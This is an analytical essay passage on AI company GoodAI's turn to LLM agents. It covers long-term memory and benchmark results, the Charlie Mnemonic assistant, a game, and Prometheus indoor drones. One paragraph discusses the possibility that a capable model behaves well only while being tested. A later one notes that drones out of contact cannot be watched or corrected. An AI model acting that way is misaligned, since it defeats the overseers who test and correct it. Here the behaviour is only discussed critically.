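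GoodAI admitted that small changes in the input could greatly change what the LLM produced. This is a serious problem for a planner. Suppose each step of a plan succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of completing 20 steps without an error is then

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If each step of a 20-step task has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of completing every step without a failure is about 82%. The program around the model can retry a failed step, but only if it detects the failure. A more reliable model makes every step more likely to succeed.

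Much of the later progress in reasoning did come from training the models. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on reinforcement learning with tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Models trained this way learned to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between strategies. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, describes this training as a way to gain new capabilities by using more computing power.

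Breaking problems into steps was one of the jobs GoodAI had given to the program around the model. Better models can also make such programs less valuable. Willison recalls that agents taking 15 minutes or more to research a report were popular in early 2025, then went out of fashion when GPT-5 Thinking could produce comparable results in a fraction of the time.

Rosa partly expected this. In the same January 2024 post, he predicted that GPT-5 would reason ten times better, an improvement in the model itself, and bring agents closer to carrying out long plans reliably. The premise holds up better for tools and memory. A coding agent still needs a program to run its code and return the errors, and a program can store text without changing the model's weights. But GoodAI depended on other companies for better reasoning, and those companies could build agents too. Anthropic, for example, makes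 both the coding agent Claude Code and the models it uses.

### When the change happened

Rosa and GoodAI have dated the change in several ways:

| Date of statement | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Rosa | Memetic Badger will remain the focus of research in 2022 |
| April 2023 | Rosa | Work on memetic Badger will continue, alongside AI Game |
| July 2023 | GoodAI | The company started on LLM-driven agents in 2021 |
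| January 2024 | Rosa | GoodAI realised the potential of LLMs in 2021/2022; the "primary shift" came in 2023 |
| 2024 | Kabát | Rosa recalls that GPT-3 changed everything and that GoodAI then moved its focus entirely |
| January 2025 | Rosa | GoodAI's mission changed significantly in 2024 |

Most of these statements are compatible because they refer to different changes. GoodAI began building LLM agents for the game in about 2021, made them its main work in 2023 and redefined its mission in 2024. The shift is described as a single "critical decision" in the January 2024 argument, but these dates suggest it was gradual.

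Rosa's recollection about GPT-3 fits the dates least well. He told Kabát that GPT-3 had proved able to generalise beyond its training data. But his review of 2020, written about eight months after GPT-3 appeared, mentions neither the model nor AI Game. Yet he also told Forbes, when asked about ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, that both had surprised him. He said their predecessors had not been great, and he had found it difficult to see how more data and training could improve them.

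ChatGPT is a more likely trigger for the company-wide change. In GoodAI's *CzechCrunch Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), Rosa called it "just a step before general AI", though it was not autonomous and could not learn from its mistakes. By April he was in San Francisco meeting investors. GPT-3 and similar models probably made the game workable, and ChatGPT then convinced Rosa to build the company around LLMs. This is an inference from the order of events, since Rosa has not described it this way.

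### Were products always the primary objective?

In the January 2024 post, Rosa also wrote that GoodAI's primary objective had "always" been to develop practical products and not only to pursue science. However, he told Kabát that he had founded GoodAI to do basic research towards general AI, and in January 2025 he wrote that it had begun as "a fundamental research company". In April 2023 he told Forbes that the company had focused on fundamental research two years earlier, but that commercialisation had been his "real goal".

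These accounts can be reconciled if the intended product was general AI itself. Rosa's 2015 business model relied on selling artificial brains that the research was supposed to produce. By 2024, however, "products" meant a game, a personal assistant and software for drones. Rosa said in 2022 that AI Game was partly a business decision but mainly a matter of curiosity. In *AI People*, Rosa (2024) recalled that the game had started as a playground for experiments on the way to general AI, and the biography under that post still called it a commercial "stepping stone". Rosa wanted products from the beginning, but the claim that they were always the primary objective does not fit how he described the company before 2023.

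### Pausing AI and aligning stronger models

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Rosa told Forbes that calls to slow down were "downright foolish". He agreed that AI needed care and sensible regulation, and said he would not want to take untested drugs. But he thought that heavy regulation would slow innovation, that a six-month pause would solve nothing, and that ten years of "hysteria" had not improved anything either. He believed developers would make AI safe by training and testing real systems, not by writing theoretical articles. He considered AI as unlikely as a meteor to kill everyone.

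Some years earlier, Rosa had told Red Herring that a different open letter, to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, was a good starting point for a wider discussion of safety. That letter concerned one use of AI, whereas the 2023 letter would have held back the models GoodAI now depended on.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who signed the pause letter, explained that it did not ban AI research (Sharma, 2025). Its purpose was to let regulation catch up before companies developed and released more powerful models. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking added that a pause would give people time to work out how to build the technology safely. In another episode, the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy argued that the danger was so great partly because developers did not understand their own systems and might not notice if something was wrong.

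Rosa's point about testing is reasonable, but the proposed pause would still have let researchers test existing models. One can also oppose a pause without dismissing the risks. Mark Coeckelbergh, an ethicist associated with a Prague research centre, called a suspension "too crude a measure", according to *AI is why we should NOT set aside human judgement* (Institute of Philosophy, Czech Academy of Sciences, 2023).

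Rosa told Forbes that GoodAI's own agent could inadvertently decide to do something dangerous, and that nobody would be able to control billions of such agents. He found it reassuring that in 2023 the agent was slow enough for people to watch what it was doing, and that agents could not yet learn from their mistakes. But he expected agents to become faster, and GoodAI was working to enable them to learn from their mistakes.

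In a January 2024 post, Rosa bet that people would find it easier to align powerful models with human values than weaker ones. He also expected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to turn out to be false. Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Rosa gave no argument in the post, but he had suggested one a year earlier, when he told CzechCrunch that a model can refuse to cooperate with a user if it understands that the user is trying to manipulate it, and that a weaker model might fail to do this.

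The opposing view is that a more capable model may know better what people want without adopting it as its goal, and may be better at behaving well only while people are testing it. It would also do more damage if its training had gone wrong. Rosa could win his bet without refuting the orthogonality thesis, which is about what combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Developers might give strong models good goals even though bad ones remained just as possible.

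### Outside commentary

Outsiders have published very little about GoodAI's change of strategy. The Czech and Slovak press mostly interviewed Rosa, and so repeated his account. Kabát's remark about shorter-term goals was about 2019, before GoodAI started working on LLM agents, and may reflect the company's client work.

Laub heard Rosa present the game's characters at a machine-learning conference in Prague in June 2023 and called it "an awesome talk", but did not comment on the strategy. In an interview with DailyAI, Radovan Kavický, who works on AI in Slovakia, still counted Rosa among the people trying to reach general AI. No former employee appears to have described the decision publicly. Almost all the evidence for GoodAI's reasons therefore comes from Rosa, who gave his fullest explanation only after the change.

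## Agents with long-term memory and the products built on them

GoodAI addressed language models' lack of memory with long-term memory (LTM), a store of past material outside the LLM. A program retrieves relevant material from the store and adds it to the model's input. By early 2024, LTM was at the centre of the company's research, and GoodAI intended both its personal assistant and its game to use it.

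### How the memory works

GoodAI's agents of 2023 kept their conversations, thoughts, plans, observations and skills in a vector database. A separate neural network turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. To search the database, the program turns a query into a vector as well and looks for the stored vectors closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

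sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|),

where q is the query's vector and m the memory's. It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

*Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that GoodAI later used as its baseline. When a message arrives, the agent writes several queries and retrieves matching passages that are not already in the context window. After the LLM replies, the agent can update a scratchpad, a short structured note that stays in the model's input.

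Suppose a user corrects an earlier fact:

1. In March the user mentions that her sister Anna lives in Brno. The program stores the message, and the agent notes "Anna: Brno" in the scratchpad.
2. In May she writes that Anna has moved to Ostrava. The program stores this as a second memory and leaves the first in place. The agent changes the scratchpad to "Anna: Ostrava".
3. In July she asks for a train to Anna's. The agent searches for "where Anna lives", and the March message scores 0.84 and the May message 0.79. The program puts both into the input along with the scratchpad, and the LLM works out that Ostrava is the current answer.

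If the agent had failed to update the scratchpad and the program had retrieved only the most similar passage, the user would have got a train to Brno. Similarity depends on topic, and an outdated fact has the same topic as its correction. GoodAI's 2023 agents ranked memories by recency as well as similarity, which makes this error less likely.

### In what sense this is learning

GoodAI called long-term memory the foundation for continual learning, which means learning from experience while in use. In the example, however, the LLM's weights stayed the same, so if the user deleted the database and the scratchpad, the agent would return to exactly the state it was in before March.

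The agent as a whole, the LLM together with its store, has learned in the sense that its past experience changes how it behaves. It can learn both facts and instructions this way, such as how to write to a particular colleague. Badger had a similar division between fixed weights and a changing state. Adding a memory doesn't overwrite an older one, so the store avoids catastrophic forgetting, but the agent can't use a memory that the program fails to retrieve.

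The agent's learning is limited because the LLM has to reread each lesson whenever it needs it, and it can follow a written instruction only as well as its training allows. A thousand games of chess would improve the agent's play only if it could put what it had learned into a few useful sentences, whereas changes to the weights can also store skills that are hard to put into words.

### The LTM Benchmark

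GoodAI released a test of such memory, the LTM Benchmark, in February 2024 and presented a paper on it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The test is a single long conversation in which the tester keeps switching between tasks. For example, the tester might ask the agent to add toothpaste to a shopping list, then the tester might introduce itself as Liam and return to the list much later. Trivia questions fill any gaps. Many other tests at the time hid a fact in a long text and asked the model about it once.

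There are 11 kinds of task. In one, a shopping list changes six times and the agent must give the final list. In another, the agent must work out the details of a secret meeting from three cryptic messages. In others, it must recall a joke from a given number of hours ago or append a quotation to a particular later reply.

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues ran each kind of task three times and averaged the results. They varied the memory span, the stretch of conversation over which a task's information is spread, from 2,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments in which LLMs process text). The maximum score was 11 points, except in the 2k test, which omitted one task and had a maximum of 10. The "isolated" column gives scores for the same tasks without switching.

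| System | Context window | Isolated | 2k | 32k | 120k | 200k | 500k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B with LTM | 8,000 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 turbo with LTM | 16,384 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
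| Claude 3 Opus with LTM | 16,384 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

Memory helped most when the conversation was longer than the model's context window. Llama 3 rose from almost zero to about 5 points. Claude 3 Opus gained 1.3 points at 200k tokens and 1.5 at 500k, but lost 1.7 at both 32k and 120k. Window sizes explain much of this pattern. GoodAI limited the versions with memory to a window of about 16,000 tokens, so memory replaced most of Claude's window. At the shorter spans, Claude without memory could read everything relevant, while the version with memory had to find it first. The scores typically have a standard deviation of about one point, so Llama's gain is clear but Claude's gains and losses are only suggestive.

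GoodAI says on its company page that its GPT-4 agents with memory outperformed plain GPT-4 at continual learning. In the paper's results, this holds only at the two longest spans. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also conclude that short-context models with memory do as well as or better than models with larger contexts, but Gemini 1.5 Pro beat every agent with memory at every span from 32k upwards. Sending 16,000 tokens instead of several hundred thousand still costs less per reply, because providers charge by the token.

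In the 2k results, everything Llama 3 needed was in the last 2,000 tokens, well within its window, but it scored 1.9 without memory and 6.9 with it. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues suggest that retrieval has a "focusing" effect because it gives the model a short input with fewer distractions. They also found that models sometimes mixed up information from different repetitions of a task, and that recall alone does not solve this. Anna's move to Ostrava is a small example of the same problem.

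Running all the tests cost about $7,200 and took 142 hours, so there were only three repetitions. GPT-4 turbo scored some of the answers and made occasional mistakes. GoodAI's memory system also beat MemGPT and MemoryBank when all three used the same small model. At 500k, it scored 4.7, compared with 2.0 for MemGPT and 3.6 for MemoryBank. This comparison is less persuasive because GoodAI designed both the test and one of the three systems, though it published its code and data.

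The benchmark did not measure gradual learning, and Castillo-Bolado and colleagues left tests of transfer between tasks to future work. GoodAI had shown that an agent could remember over a long conversation, a more modest result than the gradual accumulation of skills that the company still lists as a guiding principle on its company page.

Much stronger models have since replaced all those in the table, so these scores are out of date. Memory has become an ordinary feature, and by the end of 2025 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all draw on a user's earlier conversations. Continual learning in a stronger sense than recalling past conversations remains a research problem, and *AI in early 2026* (Kinas, 2026) lists it among thirteen areas of current work.

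### Charlie Mnemonic

GoodAI released Charlie Mnemonic, a personal assistant built on its memory system, as open-source software on 1 March 2024. In *Introducing Charlie Mnemonic*, Alloin, Hovorka and colleagues (2024) called it the first personal assistant with long-term memory. That claim is doubtful because MemGPT had appeared in 2023 and OpenAI had begun testing memory in ChatGPT about two weeks before Charlie's release.

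Charlie combined long-term, short-term and episodic memory. Alloin and colleagues do not define the last two, but short-term memory usually means the recent conversation, and the benchmark paper uses "episodic" for finding memories by when something happened. Charlie used OpenAI's GPT-4 as its LLM, and add-ons let it run Python code, send emails and control drones.

Alloin and colleagues distinguished their system from simple retrieval because new information could modify or build on earlier memories. For example, a user could add to a shopping list over several weeks, ask for the whole list and then start a new one. This is a real difference, but the system still works by selecting text and putting it into the prompt.

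The store never deleted anything. If a user told Charlie to stop doing something, it stopped, but the original instruction stayed in storage. Keeping everything is hard to reconcile with privacy, which Alloin and colleagues called a cornerstone of the design. The store was on the user's computer, but prompts went to OpenAI, along with any memories the program had added to them. GoodAI planned to avoid sending them by running the LLM locally too.

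By September 2024, when GoodAI released *Charlie Mnemonic Update 4*, users could switch to Anthropic's models and search old messages as they typed. Charlie now asked for confirmation before sending an email, unless the user turned this off. Alloin and colleagues had written that further development depended on making a profit, and had planned a mobile app and a commercial version. In October 2026, GoodAI's home page still described Charlie in nearly the same words as at its launch and didn't mention the app or the commercial version.

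### AI People

Rosa announced GoodAI's game, by then called *AI People*, in April 2024. The alpha, an early test version costing $10 a month, followed in September. From December, players could run the language models on their own computers, which meant GoodAI didn't have to pay for each query. But home computers can run only fairly small models, which tend to be worse at planning.

The game's current status is unclear. In a November 2025 biography on his blog, Rosa still listed it among the things he was working on. In July 2026, almost two years after the alpha, GoodAI's company page still described it as a game that "will feature" agents with long-term memory. By October 2026, GoodAI's home page did not list it among the company's projects. Neither page gives player numbers, so it is hard to judge how well the game did.

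Rosa's other games have not obviously adopted its technology. In November 2025 a reader of his blog asked when such AI would reach the pirate drones in *Space Engineers*. Rosa answered that work on NPCs would start soon and that there were already prototypes from two or three years earlier. In September 2026 he described the NPCs of *Space Engineers 2* in *Marek’s Dev Diary* (Rosa, 2026). They warn nearby allies, retreat depending on their health and look for new cover if a player destroys theirs. He does not mention language models, and developers can produce all these behaviours with hand-written rules.

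### From assistant to drones

GoodAI's work on drones grew out of its agents. Before Charlie's release, GoodAI had taught an LLM agent to fly a quadcopter through the drone's programming interface. The company then developed a drone platform called Groundstation and presented a customisable dock in June 2025.

The next project, Prometheus, is an effort to build swarms of drones that can work inside buildings without a pilot, GPS or a radio signal. Rosa (2025) reported in *Prometheus* that four engineers had built two working drones and a separate prototype charging dock in four months.

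Software on the drone sends the LLM a goal and a text description of what the camera shows, and the LLM returns commands such as take_off(), move_to(x, y, z) or land(). A separate controller on the drone carries them out, so the LLM does not control the motors itself. If the goal is to search the second floor and the description includes an open door, the LLM may give a position beyond the door, and the drone's own software finds a path there without hitting the frame. The next description covers the room behind it. This is much the same loop as in the AI Game prototype, with a drone in place of a character.

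The drone navigates using SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), building a map of its surroundings while working out its own position on that map. Splitting the work between the LLM and the controller makes sense because, as Gorpynich (2026) points out in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, most of a drone's decisions have to come within milliseconds. Gorpynich, a software developer, has Claude fly a cheap drone with similar text commands, though that drone has no obstacle sensors. A hobbyist can now build the language-model part of such a system, so GoodAI's advantage, if it has one, is more likely to lie in navigation and hardware.

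Rosa traced Prometheus to GoodAI's research on agents, spatial reasoning, simulation and control. He did not list long-term memory, which had been the foundation of the company's agents two years earlier.

### What the drones can do so far

In the same November 2025 post, Rosa announced that GoodAI would turn Prometheus into a separate venture, GoodAI Swarm Robotics. He was looking for a founding chief executive to run trials with customers and raise money. The venture would sell complete systems and perhaps license its software to other drone makers.

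In 2026, GoodAI scanned its offices with a laser sensor on a drone and built a simulator from the scans. According to GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2026), a real drone then flew into a building through a window, passed through smoke and narrow corridors and came out again, while people guided it "by a few clicks of a mouse". In June, GoodAI's *Prometheus V2 Prototype* (2026) described a drone that explores and scans on its own. GoodAI was then looking for fire brigades, inspection companies and others to try it.

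The project's web page, GoodAI's *Prometheus*, mixes results with ambitions. Its opening describes in the present tense drones that each run their own AI model on board, but the roadmap lower down places this in the last of three phases.

| Capability | Demonstrated by mid-2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor flight without GPS or a pilot | Real prototypes | Greater reliability near glass and in heavy smoke |
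| Control by an LLM | One real drone, with the LLM in the cloud | An LLM on board every drone |
| Swarms | Several drones in simulation | Coordinated flight in real buildings |
| Charging | A prototype drone that finds its dock, lands and recharges | Reliable docking and continuous operation |
| Firefighting | One drone on a test course, guided by mouse clicks | A swarm that takes spoken orders and reports victims and fires |

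GoodAI illustrates the last of these plans with a video that it labels as an AI-generated concept. The claim that the drones need no signal also needs qualifying. When a reader asked how a drone could lose its signal and still use an LLM in the cloud, Rosa replied that running the model on the drone was the goal and that his team was working on it. The second prototype may well explore without a signal, since mapping and path-finding can run on board, but the main attraction of the design is a drone that can also reason about its mission while out of contact.

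GoodAI describes Prometheus as "dual-use by design". It intends to start with rescue and industrial work, but says it is open to defence uses that fit European security and democratic values, such as logistics in contested areas. It doesn't explain how it would decide which uses qualify. GoodAI argues that people would remain in command because they set the goals and constraints. But without a radio link, they can set these only before the drone leaves, and they can't correct it if it misunderstands them. They also couldn't watch what the drone was doing while it was out of contact in a basement, so Rosa's 2023 reassurance about GoodAI's agent would not apply.

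### GoodAI in late 2026

In October 2026 GoodAI's stated mission was still to develop safe general AI as fast as possible, help humanity and understand the universe. Its home page listed Swarm Robotics, long-term memory, Charlie Mnemonic and LLM agents as projects, but there was recent news only about the drones.

GoodAI most recently stated its wider purpose in "The Society of AI Persons", a post of 14 August 2026. In its one-line summary, the company says that the path to a resilient civilisation leads through the "co-evolution of humans and AIs". The idea of a resilient civilisation had appeared earlier, in May 2024, when Rosa (2024) proposed a Society for Resilient Civilization to make sure that AI would benefit everyone and that nobody would monopolise it. In a follow-up that June, Rosa (2024) opposed banning or over-regulating AI and argued that people should put as much effort as possible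 into useful AI tools, which would create an ecosystem strong enough to withstand the harmful exceptions.

GoodAI began with a different theory of change, in which the benefit had to wait for a machine that improves itself. Now every useful assistant or rescue drone is supposed to make society a little more resilient. Rosa's biography connects his games and drones to the same aim. The argument is stronger for harms small enough for a society to absorb and learn from than for a single failure too large to recover from, which is the kind that people who favour stricter limits on AI worry about most.

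Co-evolution adds the idea that AIs will also develop as part of this society. If GoodAI means "persons" literally, this departs from its plans for Charlie, which was supposed to act only on its user's behalf and according to that user's wishes. A person normally has their own interests, which might conflict with the user's.
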